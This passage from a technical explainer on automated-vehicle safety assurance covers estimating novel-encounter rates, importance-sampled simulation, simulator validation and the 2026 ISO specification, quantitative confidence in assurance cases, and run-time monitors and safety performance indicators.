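and its estimated probability is r* divided by N, the total number of encounters. For kinds not yet seen, r is zero. Adding up their probabilities gives

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ N_1 / N

If a fleet has had 10,000 encounters and 50 kinds occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. This is because, if one encounter were removed from the log at random, the chance that the remaining 9,999 included no other of its kind would be exactly 50 in 10,000. At that rate, a car with 20 encounters an hour would meet a new kind about every ten hours. If another 25 kinds occurred exactly twice, the 95% interval for the estimate is roughly 0.3% to 0.7%.

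The estimate depends on how analysts classify encounters. If they describe encounters in enough detail, every one is unique and the estimate is 100%, but if they use only a few broad kinds, none will have occurred just once and the estimate is zero. Two developers can therefore compare their figures only if they use the same classification. Like the bounds from road tests, the formula assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. It estimates how often new kinds of encounter occur but not how dangerous they are, so a man carrying a ladder and a child lying in the road would count equally if both were new.

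*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) builds on the problem of how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards. The method adds a hypothetical category with a chosen frequency to the known ones, then calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs to include every category at a given confidence level. The calculation can also be reversed to find the rarest category that a dataset of a given size would probably contain. For a single category, the formula is the same as the one for a clean record. At 95% confidence, 10,000 encounters would include any given category that occurs more often than about once in 3,300 encounters. That may be adequate for lane changes, but a pedestrian being thrown into the car's path is much rarer.

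### Simulating dangerous moments more often

Developers can add rare conditions to a simulation, but they need a way to convert the results into a real-world rate. An ordinary simulation is slow because it produces dangerous events as rarely as real traffic does. To estimate a crash rate to within 20% at an 80% confidence level, it must produce about 41 crashes. If one lane change in 100,000 ends in a crash, that takes about 4.1 million simulated lane changes.

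Importance sampling generates the dangerous situations more often and gives each resulting crash less weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(x_i) × f(x_i) / f*(x_i)

Here n is the number of simulated situations and x_i is one of them. The indicator I is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The model of real traffic produces situation x_i with probability f, and the simulation produces it with probability f*.

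Suppose drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 lane changes, and the simulation raises this to one in ten. Each dangerous cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth. Among 1,000 simulated lane changes, 100 are dangerous, and the car crashes in 20 of them. The estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or two per 100,000. An ordinary simulation would need 50,000 lane changes, on average, to produce one crash. The estimate is unbiased only if the simulation can generate every situation in which the car might crash, because a situation it never generates adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the road.

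Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, tested the method on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. They began with 403,581 lane changes recorded by instrumented cars in Michigan, and kept about 174,000 in which the car behind was closing on the one that cut in. They used these to model the speed of the vehicle cutting in, the gap it left and the time to collision. An automatic search then adjusted the simulation towards smaller gaps and shorter times. Estimating the crash rate took 4,020 simulated miles, compared with 47.1 million miles of normal driving, about 11,700 times as many.

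Much of that gain came from skipping uneventful driving, because the instrumented cars covered 7.6 miles for each of these lane changes. For conflicts, in which the car comes too close to the other vehicle, the saving in miles was about 2,800-fold, but the number of simulated lane changes fell only 16-fold, from 5,900 to 364. If the crash simulations were about as short as those for conflicts, importance sampling alone reduced the number of lane changes for crashes about 70-fold. That is still a large saving, and for conflicts the accelerated and ordinary simulations converged on the same rate.

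The method weakens as the number of variables grows. The cut-in here has three variables, but a motorway journey involves many vehicles making decisions for hours. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by changing the behaviour of only a few vehicles at critical moments and leaving the rest to drive normally. This approach suits crashes because few of them involve many vehicles. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. In simulated motorway driving, the approach made evaluation several orders of magnitude faster.

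### A wrong model of traffic

The weights correct for the exaggerated danger in the simulation, but they can't correct for errors in the traffic model. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously once in 2,000 lane changes, rather than once in 10,000 as the model assumes. The true crash rate is then ten per 100,000, but the simulation's estimate is still two. A million more runs would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

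Such an error may leave a comparison between two cars valid if it affects both equally. However, if one car handles sudden braking badly and the other handles cut-ins badly, a model with too few dangerous cut-ins would favour the second car and could reverse the ranking.

Traffic models are most likely to be wrong about rare behaviour, because there is the least data on it. Feng and colleagues built their model from data on motorway driving in daylight on dry roads, so its results apply to those conditions. They also simulated traffic with standard driver models that other researchers had calibrated in Virginia and Shanghai, and the resulting speeds and gaps looked clearly unnatural. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies behavioural, kinematic and distributional biases in existing simulations of dangerous events, and uses real crashes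 to guide the simulated drivers.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) instead adjusts how often simulated drivers make particular errors until the types of crash match real statistics. The method assumes that crashes increase in proportion to the frequency of the error that causes them. This holds only for small changes, so the method repeats the adjustment in steps. Matching crash statistics is a useful check on how a model represents rare events, for which ordinary driving data are scarce. But different mixtures of errors can produce the same crash totals, and an automated car may respond well to one kind of error and badly to another. Real drivers may also behave differently around automated cars, as *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* acknowledges, and crash records from before those cars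 arrived contain no evidence of such changes.

### Comparing a simulator with the track

Engineers check a simulator by running the same manoeuvre in it and on a test track or road. They align the two recordings in time and compare what the sensors detected, how the car moved and whether it passed the test. The physical tests should be ones the engineers did not use to tune the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 132 made some direct or matched comparison. But only 55 used a reference in which the scene, the sensors and the controls were all real, and five of those relied on recordings without a physical experiment.

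Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 the car's behaviour, 37 its physical dynamics and 34 safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three compared all four. The choice of measurement matters because more realistic images may make no difference to how a car drives, while a small timing error can determine whether it crashes. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car whose brakes act a tenth of a second later than in the simulator travels 1.4 metres further. If the simulated car stopped one metre short of a pedestrian, the real one would hit them.

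Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want developers to publish paired pass and fail results, and to separate two kinds of error. False confidence means that a car passes in simulation but fails in reality. A false alarm is the reverse, and wastes engineers' time. Suppose a developer runs 200 scenarios both ways, with these invented results:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
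| Passes in simulation | 170 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 14 | 10 |

The simulator agrees with the track 90% of the time, but a simulator that passed every car in every scenario would agree 92% of the time. The miss rate is more useful than the agreement rate. The simulator missed six of the 16 real failures, or 38%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 65%. Narrowing that interval requires more real failures, so it makes sense to choose more scenarios in which the car is close to failing.

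Paired tests can also show how much physical testing the simulator could replace. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, a method that uses control variates, a standard statistical technique for correcting a small sample with a large related one. The developer adjusts the failure rate from the track according to whether the paired scenarios were harder or easier in simulation than the full simulated set. This works if the pairs are a random sample of that set. With the results in the table, even unlimited simulation would improve the estimate of the failure rate only as much as about 50 more track tests would, though the simulator could still be excellent for finding faults.

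Several kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. Repeating a simulation reduces chance variation but does not correct errors in the model. Two simulators may agree and both be wrong about what happens on the track. A recording of a real drive can show whether a network detects a cyclist, but not what would have happened if the car had braked, because the recorded scene does not respond to what the car does.

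Even after a careful comparison, someone has to decide whether a simulation is close enough to reality. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines virtual and physical testing. Its traffic oscillated more than real traffic, but its developers judged the differences acceptable and the platform highly credible. The extra oscillation might not matter when testing navigation but might make the results of an emergency braking test misleading. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) adopts a definition of credibility as the quality that leads people to believe or trust a simulation's results. Developers can't produce credibility objectively, but they can support it with evidence that the simulation is valid for a particular use.

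Independent checks are also scarce. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for assessing credibility and finds that they rely largely on what developers report about their own models, which is a serious weakness when the models come from outside suppliers. All five also assess models individually, such as a tyre or radar model, but a simulator connects many models, and their small errors can add up.

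### The ISO specification of 2026

*Qualification of virtual test environments* (ISO/PAS 34506:2026) addresses whole simulators. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and was published on 7 October (ISO, 2026). Highways News reported it on 5 November as the first international scheme for qualifying simulators for automated vehicles (*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*). Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work.

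The specification sets out criteria and procedures for assessing a simulator at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Use matters because a simulator that is good enough for motorways may be unsuitable for a city. The assessment covers open-loop tests, in which the system responds to a fixed stream of inputs, and closed-loop tests, in which its actions change what happens next. In the March 2026 draft, ISO named developers, testing organisations and regulators as the intended users, and said the approach might extend to tests that connect the simulator to real hardware or a whole vehicle.

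The specification does not cover the validation of individual models, so an assessor still needs separate evidence that, for example, the lidar model is accurate in snow. It also does not cover the performance of the driving system. Qualification means that the simulator is suitable for testing a car, but the assessor must still decide whether the car's simulated results are good enough. Manufacturers can use the specification to support an application under the new United Nations rules, which combine simulation with track and road tests, but they must still meet those rules.

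Simulation methods are also changing. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driving-software developer that contributed to the specification, welcomed it but said it should develop further to cover the latest methods. Some newer simulators learn from recorded drives to generate what a car's sensors would detect. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a simulator that closely matches the recordings may still be inaccurate when the car leaves the recorded path, as it does whenever it brakes or swerves differently from the original driver.

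## Confidence in an assurance case

By the end of testing, a developer may have a crash record, a set of integrity levels, a coverage figure and results from a qualified simulator. These measure different things, so nobody can add them up, yet a regulator has to reach one decision about the car. Tate (2019) warned in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing on military testing, that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety.

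### The parts of a case

Suppose a developer wants to show that its driverless taxi stops for pedestrians. A much simplified case could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | At up to 50 km/h, the taxi stops before it reaches any pedestrian who is in its path and at least 30 metres ahead |
| Claim 1 | The sensors detect every such pedestrian at 30 metres |
| Claim 2 | The taxi starts to brake within half a second of detection |
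| Claim 3 | Braking reduces its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second |
| Argument | From 50 km/h, the taxi travels 7 metres before it brakes and 19 metres while braking, which is less than 30 |
| Evidence | Track tests with dummies, timing logs and brake measurements |
| Assumption | The road is not icy |

An assumption is a claim that the developer treats as true without supporting it. The assumption that ice will not weaken the taxi's braking matters because, at a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, the taxi would slide for almost 100 metres.

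A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a road log showing that the taxi failed to detect a pedestrian 20 metres away. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim lacks support. If every dummy in the track tests stood upright, the tests are poor evidence that the taxi will stop for wheelchair users, even if it would. The developer can respond by running more tests or narrowing the claim.

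The developer usually writes the case and reviews it before a certification authority decides whether to accept it. The usual criterion, given in *LLMs as Judges* (2025), is that the case has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence. Reviewers need considerable expertise to apply this criterion, and authors often wrongly assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. A single figure for confidence in the whole case would make the decision easier, but only if the figure were meaningful.

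### Thirty claims at 99%

Suppose the full case depends on 30 claims all being true, and an assessor has 99% Bayesian confidence in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

An assessor who cannot assume that claims are independent can instead add up their chances of being false. If there are 30 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 30%, so confidence that all 30 are true is at least 70%. It is exactly 70% if no two claims can be false together, and 99% if a false claim always means that all the others are false too.

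These figures apply to the list of claims, and the taxi might be safe even if one claim were false. For example, a taxi that took 0.6 seconds to start braking would violate claim 2 but still stop within 28 metres.

Shared assumptions can make both figures too high. Suppose the assessor arrived at each 99% by assuming that engineers labelled the test data correctly, but is only 90% sure that they did. If the assessor would have no confidence in the case when the labels are wrong, the 74% falls to 67% and the 70% falls to 63%. Adding the doubts together allows for any dependence between the claims, but only if the assessor has already included every doubt in the 99%.

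Missing claims are a worse problem because the calculation doesn't account for them. A developer who forgot about wheelchair users would still get 74%, and one who deleted ten of the 30 claims would get 82%. The assessor can add a claim that the list is complete, but with 80% confidence in that claim, the sum of doubts guarantees only 50% confidence overall. It is also hard to see what evidence would justify 80% rather than 60% or 95%.

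Both methods also give very low confidence for cases of realistic size. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, found an average of 110 items of evidence in six published cases. If an assessor had 99% confidence in each item and the items were independent, confidence in all of them would be 33%, and the sum of doubts would not guarantee any confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of an argument that an AI model could not give meaningful help to cyber attackers. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought this would be very hard to justify, particularly for judgements about future events.

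### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network can represent the dependence that these simple methods ignore. The analyst draws a node for each uncertain statement, links the statements that influence one another, and specifies how probable each one is given those that influence it. Software then updates the probabilities when evidence arrives.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an autonomous taxi's braking software is correct. If the program that judges the test results works, a test campaign always passes correct software and passes faulty software 5% of the time. There is a 10% chance that this program is broken and passes everything. One successful campaign raises confidence in the software to 98.4%. A second, judged by the same program, raises it only to 98.9%. An assessor who treated the two campaigns as independent would calculate 99.8%, underestimating the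 remaining doubt by a factor of almost five.

Someone has to supply a probability for every node and link in the network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, work through a similar example and admit that its probabilities were "plucked from the air". They think the benefit comes from varying the inputs to find out which ones matter, which seems right. In the example above, the shared judging program is worth more attention than a third test campaign.

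Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allows an assessor to assign some of the probability to "don't know" when evidence is missing. *Belief* in a claim is the share that supports it, and *plausibility* is everything except the share that counts against it.

Suppose the taxi stops for pedestrians at night only if its camera detects them and its brakes work. The assessor gives the brakes a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of failing, independently of the camera. The evidence about the camera is either missing or evenly balanced:

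| Evidence about the camera | Bayesian network, starting from 50% | Dempster-Shafer, belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0% to 90% |
| Evenly balanced | 45% | 45% to 45% |

Without evidence, the Bayesian network keeps its starting value of 50% for the camera and multiplies it by 90% to get 45%. Dempster-Shafer theory assigns all the probability for the camera to "don't know", so belief is 0% × 90% = 0% and plausibility is 100% × 90% = 90%. If the evidence is balanced, half the probability supports the camera and half counts against it, which leaves no gap between belief and plausibility. A regulator can see from the wide range in the first row that the camera should be tested. A Bayesian could find the same range by trying every starting value from 0% to 100%, but a report that gave only the 45% would omit it.

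Dempster-Shafer theory can give implausible results when evidence conflicts. Suppose two experts investigate why a taxi failed to stop. One gives the camera a 99% chance of being responsible and the software 1%. The other gives the brakes 99% and the software 1%. Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards the combinations that conflict and assigns the software a 100% chance, although both experts thought it very unlikely to be responsible. Theorists have proposed many replacement rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled the details.

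### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The most thorough criticism of methods for quantifying confidence comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway. They examined 12 techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed a few inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

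In six techniques, good evidence could hide bad evidence. One, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, scored the support for a safety claim at 0.801 when there was strong evidence that engineers had dealt with each of 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence on one hazard so that it counted heavily against the claim. The score fell only to 0.765, high enough for the case to pass. A safety engineer would expect someone to investigate that hazard before going further.

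The technique was also sensitive to how analysts grouped the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079.

A technique based on Bayesian networks had the opposite fault and hardly responded to a vital input. In its inventors' example, an assessor who was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete was 89.5% confident that the system was safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% raised confidence in safety only to 90.0%. Lowering it to 0.1%, which would mean the assessor was almost certain that the analysis had missed a hazard, still left confidence in safety at 86.4%.

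Another technique used a questionnaire to rate the trustworthiness of a hazard log. The rating depended on whether a second person had checked the log and whether there was information on the staff's competence. A log produced and checked by two engineers known to be incompetent could therefore earn the top rating, because a record of their incompetence would count as information on their competence.

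These examples prove that the techniques can fail badly, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still be accurate on average, but say its inventors would have to show this with experiments or historical records. Most inventors had offered only a worked example with a plausible result. Few had specified how much confidence would be enough to put a system into service.

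### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose calculating confidence last. They wrote the paper after seeing existing assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning.

Assessors first judge whether the reasoning is sound. Each claim must follow from the claims below it, and a side claim states the conditions that make the step valid. For the taxi, a side claim might be that only detection, reaction time and braking determine whether it stops in time. Developers and reviewers then look for defeaters, and either resolve each one or show that it poses negligible risk. For example, ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. The case passes when no credible new information would change the verdict.

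Probability helps assessors to weigh the evidence. One measure comes from I. J. Good, who also published the method for estimating how often new kinds of encounter will turn up:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose an adequate camera would pass a daytime test 99% of the time, and an inadequate one 50%. A pass only roughly doubles the odds that the camera is adequate. If the figures for a night test are 95% and 5%, a pass multiplies the odds by 19. Passing the night test is much better evidence, even though an adequate camera fails it more often.

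Assessors can still calculate confidence in the whole case once they have accepted the reasoning. NCC Group's slides on the method (2024) say the purpose of this calculation is to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". The evaluator gives the verdict in a written statement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses software to check the logic of such cases, likewise holds that no single measurement can capture confidence.

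In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product of confidences and the sum of doubts for general use. Both make confidence in the top claim very low, and they largely ignore how the argument works. The replacement method uses a different formula for each kind of reasoning step. With confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% in three claims, the results are:

| How the three claims support the one above | Resulting confidence |
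|---|---|
| All must be true, with unknown dependence | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | 85% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same conclusion | 99.7% |

An assessor who classifies the step wrongly can therefore make a bigger error than one who misjudges the evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby also answered Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, and their answer to the extreme ones is convincing. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject a claim with strong evidence against it without calculating confidence. For an incomplete list of hazards, the new method multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5%, and 0.1% confidence in the list gives 0.09%.

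In one example, three hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and assessors have 90%, 95% and 80% confidence, respectively, in the measures against them. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the system will cope with the next hazard it meets, if the weights reflect how often each hazard occurs. But a safety case often claims that the system copes with all of its hazards, and confidence in that claim cannot be higher than 80%, the lowest of the three figures.

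The grouping problem also partly remains. The plain average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but if an analyst splits the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because smaller pieces of evidence would deserve less confidence. With their weighted formula, the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the original claim's weight. Somebody still has to judge the weights, and Graydon and Holloway had found no guidance on how to do so.

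Assurance 2.0 depends even more on people's ability to find what is wrong with a case. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers bring in outsiders to find flaws. Assurance 2.0 also requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

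One way to handle a learned component is to include the probability in the claim. Claim 1 could be that the sensors miss no more than one pedestrian in 100,000 at 30 metres. About 300,000 independent encounters without a miss would support this at a 95% confidence level, by the formula for a clean record. The top claim must then also be a rate, rather than a guarantee that the taxi will stop for every pedestrian. The regulator gets a number based on test data, and the assessors must judge whether the tests resemble conditions on the streets.

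### Whether assessors would agree

A confidence figure is of little use to a regulator if another assessor would produce a very different one, and small disagreements about individual claims can produce a large one about the whole case. If a case depends on 30 independent claims, an assessor with 99% confidence in each would get 74% for the whole case, while an assessor with 98% confidence in each would get 55%.

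Graydon and Holloway called for trials in which several people apply the same technique to the same argument. They added that agreement would not be enough, since a technique that always gave "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. The one relevant experiment they found, by Cyra and Górski, involved 31 master's students. When the same student assessed the same conclusion twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 levels on a five-level scale.

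No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether independent assessors reach the same judgement on a whole assurance case. The nearest evidence is from *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), in which two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of instances and were within one level in 97%. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised large differences. Many disagreements concerned controls that the documents described but no automatic check enforced.

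This level of agreement is decent for a scoring guide with only four levels. But assessors of an assurance case must also decide whether the argument holds and what it leaves out, and they will probably agree less about that.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make estimates more reproducible by replacing human experts with language models. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Other people can rerun the procedure and read the reasoning, which is an advantage over an expert's unexplained estimate of 95%. However, the models may share a mistaken view, so rerunning the procedure may repeat the mistake.

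*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) presents a language in which assessors describe belief with words such as "high" or "certain" instead of numbers. Each word is represented as a fuzzy set, a range with gradual boundaries, and assessors write readable rules for combining these beliefs. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) extends the method so that defeaters can lower belief and live data can update it. Words avoid false precision, but people may understand them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant, which contributed to the failure.

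Diemert and Weber estimated that assessing a case with about 350 elements would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with Dempster-Shafer theory. They did not time any assessors but assumed that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If an assessor needed an hour to read each item of evidence closely enough to look for defeaters, the Certus assessment would take about 134 hours.

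## Assurance measured in operation and after changes

An assessor reviewing a safety case judges the system as it was when engineers collected the evidence. The weather may change within the hour, and the fleet may have new software within weeks. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe traditional cases as static because they establish enough confidence to approve a system for service, and nobody expects to revise them often. A dynamic assurance case also includes measurements from operation, which can trigger changes to the system or the argument. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), keeping design evidence separate from operating evidence produces fragmented arguments that are hard to maintain as a system evolves.

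### A probability that changes as the aircraft taxis

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines an assurance measure as the probability that a stated property holds. Software can recalculate this probability while the system runs. Asaadi, Denney and Pai tested the idea in a flight simulator, on an unmanned aircraft that has to follow a centreline.

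The property is that the nose wheel stays within 2 metres of the line. The neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's heading error and its distance from the line, and a conventional controller steers according to both estimates.

Nobody knows the aircraft's true position during a real taxi run, so a second model, a Bayesian network that repeats at every time step, estimates it. The model divides the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of them within 2 metres of the line, and gives each band a probability. The probabilities depend on where the aircraft probably was a third of a second earlier, on the estimates the controller was then following, and on the current image. A set of 280 decision trees converts the image into probable positions, and a detector flags images unlike the training data. The researchers tuned the model on about 37,000 simulated images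 with known aircraft positions.

The assurance measure is the sum of the seven inner bands, about 95% in one test. The model also forecasts the next two seconds, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. The claim no longer holds once the chance of being outside the limit reaches 30%. Software on the aircraft then uses the measure and the likelihood of an overrun to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping. For example, if the forecast chance of being outside the limit were 5% now, 15% in one second and 35% in two, the aircraft could slow down at once, and stop if the next images did not improve the forecast.

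The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement about safety and needless stops. If stopping always prevents the harm, 30% is the right threshold when missing a real violation is seven-thirds as bad as stopping needlessly. That threshold may be reasonable for drifting 2 metres off the line, but it would be far too lax for leaving the runway.

Asaadi and colleagues compared the measure with the network's own position estimates in conditions that neither had met in training:

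| Test conditions | Weather in the network's training data | Violations detected, network / measure | Safe moments wrongly flagged, network / measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 | Clear | 1% / 99% | 0% / 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | Clear | 20% / 80% | 0% / 2% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | Clear and overcast | 85% / 100% | 13% / 0% |

In the first test, when the aircraft was outside the limit, the network almost always estimated that it was inside. The measure caught nearly all of those violations, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe moments. These are good results for a simple model, though they come only from simulated taxiing at constant speed.

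### Confidence scores and unfamiliar conditions

Many neural networks attach a confidence score to each output, such as 98% for "pedestrian", whereas the assurance measure applies to a property of the whole aircraft. If the aircraft is 3 metres off the line and the network correctly estimates 3 metres, the network's confidence should be high and the assurance measure close to zero. If glare spoils a single image, the network's confidence should drop, but the assurance measure can stay high because the aircraft was near the line a third of a second earlier and cannot have moved far.

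The measure is built from data and can fail in conditions the data don't cover. In a companion study of the network alone, Asaadi and colleagues modelled the error in its distance estimates. For images from clear and overcast noons, the conditions the error model had learned from, 91% of the actual errors fell inside a range that should have held about 95%. The model's uncertainty rose noticeably on foggy noons and clear evenings, and the researchers concluded that neither the network nor the error model could be trusted in those conditions. The rise in uncertainty is still useful as a warning, but the model's probabilities are not a reliable guide to the risk there.

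The threshold also has to work when the model has no information about the aircraft's position. The taxiing model is designed to spread its probability evenly over the possible positions when its inputs are unlike its data. If each of the nine bands gets an equal share, the two outer bands together get 22%, which is below the 30% threshold, so the aircraft could keep taxiing. A separate rule to stop after several unfamiliar images would prevent this.

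### A monitor that can take over

In run-time assurance, a complex controller such as a neural network drives the vehicle, a simpler monitor checks each action the controller proposes, and a fallback brings the vehicle to a safe stop if the monitor rejects an action. Salako and Muhammad call this arrangement doer, checker and fallback. The safety case has to show that the monitor detects unsafe proposals in time and that the fallback works from wherever the vehicle is at that moment. The developer no longer has to show that the neural network always proposes a safe action.

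Moving the claim to simpler parts helps, but the monitor must still locate the pedestrian. If it uses the same camera as the network, both may miss the same person. Assured Autonomy, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, supported a demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system in which a run-time monitor took over after engineers simulated a defect in the learned component. This showed that the takeover can work, but engineers can prepare more easily for a defect they choose than for one they have not thought of.

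A better controller can even make the vehicle less safe. Suppose the controller proposes 100 dangerous actions in a million miles and the monitor misses 5% of them, so five get through. Retraining cuts the dangerous proposals to 20, but most of these are cases that are also hard for the monitor, so it misses 40% of the 20 and eight get through. The developer therefore has to test the monitor again with each new controller, even if the monitor has not changed.

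Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed alarms but produces more false alarms. In these invented figures for a million miles, the controller again makes 100 dangerous proposals. Every missed alarm ends in a crash, and one in 500 needless emergency stops causes another driver to hit the car from behind.

| Monitor setting | Missed alarms | False alarms | Crashes from missed alarms | Crashes from false alarms | All crashes |
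|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Medium | 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Tolerant | 15 | 100 | 15 | 0.2 | 15.2 |

The medium setting causes the fewest crashes, but the sensitive setting might still be better if missed alarms lead to pedestrian deaths and false alarms lead only to dented bumpers. Even at the medium setting, about ten alarms in eleven are false, so an operator whose passengers complain will be tempted to choose the tolerant setting.

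A miss rate calculated over all of a monitor's decisions can also look better than it is, so a safety case needs the share of real dangers missed as well. Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed alarms. That is one missed alarm per 25,000 decisions, but if only 20 of the decisions involved a real danger, the monitor missed a tenth of the dangers.

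### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, sets requirements for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision (*Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, third edition, 2023). It requires developers to use safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail. Each indicator consists of a metric and a threshold, and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, if the claim is that a taxi starts to brake within half a second of detecting a pedestrian, the indicator could be that no more than one in 10,000 recorded responses takes longer.

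If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false as stated, even if nobody has been hurt. Staying within the threshold does not show the claim is true, because an indicator detects only some violations. For example, a log of a taxi's slow responses to pedestrians omits any pedestrian the taxi never detected. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, and leading indicators count warning signs, such as unexpected emergency stops. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

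Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work through a breach on the taxiing aircraft, using illustrative numbers. The aircraft has a back-up that disconnects the neural network when its position estimates go wrong. The back-up worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, or 75%. They set the threshold at two failures in ten taxi runs on a wet runway at dusk. The operator then lets the aircraft drift further before the back-up acts, to get aircraft off the runway sooner, and the back-up fails four times in ten runs by the original definition. They add the new results to the old ones and recalculate the risk:

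| | Before | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up works when needed | 75% (24 of 32) | 71% (30 of 42) |
| Runway markings obscured | 5% (10 of 200) | 6.7% (14 of 210) |
| Chance of leaving the side of the runway | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

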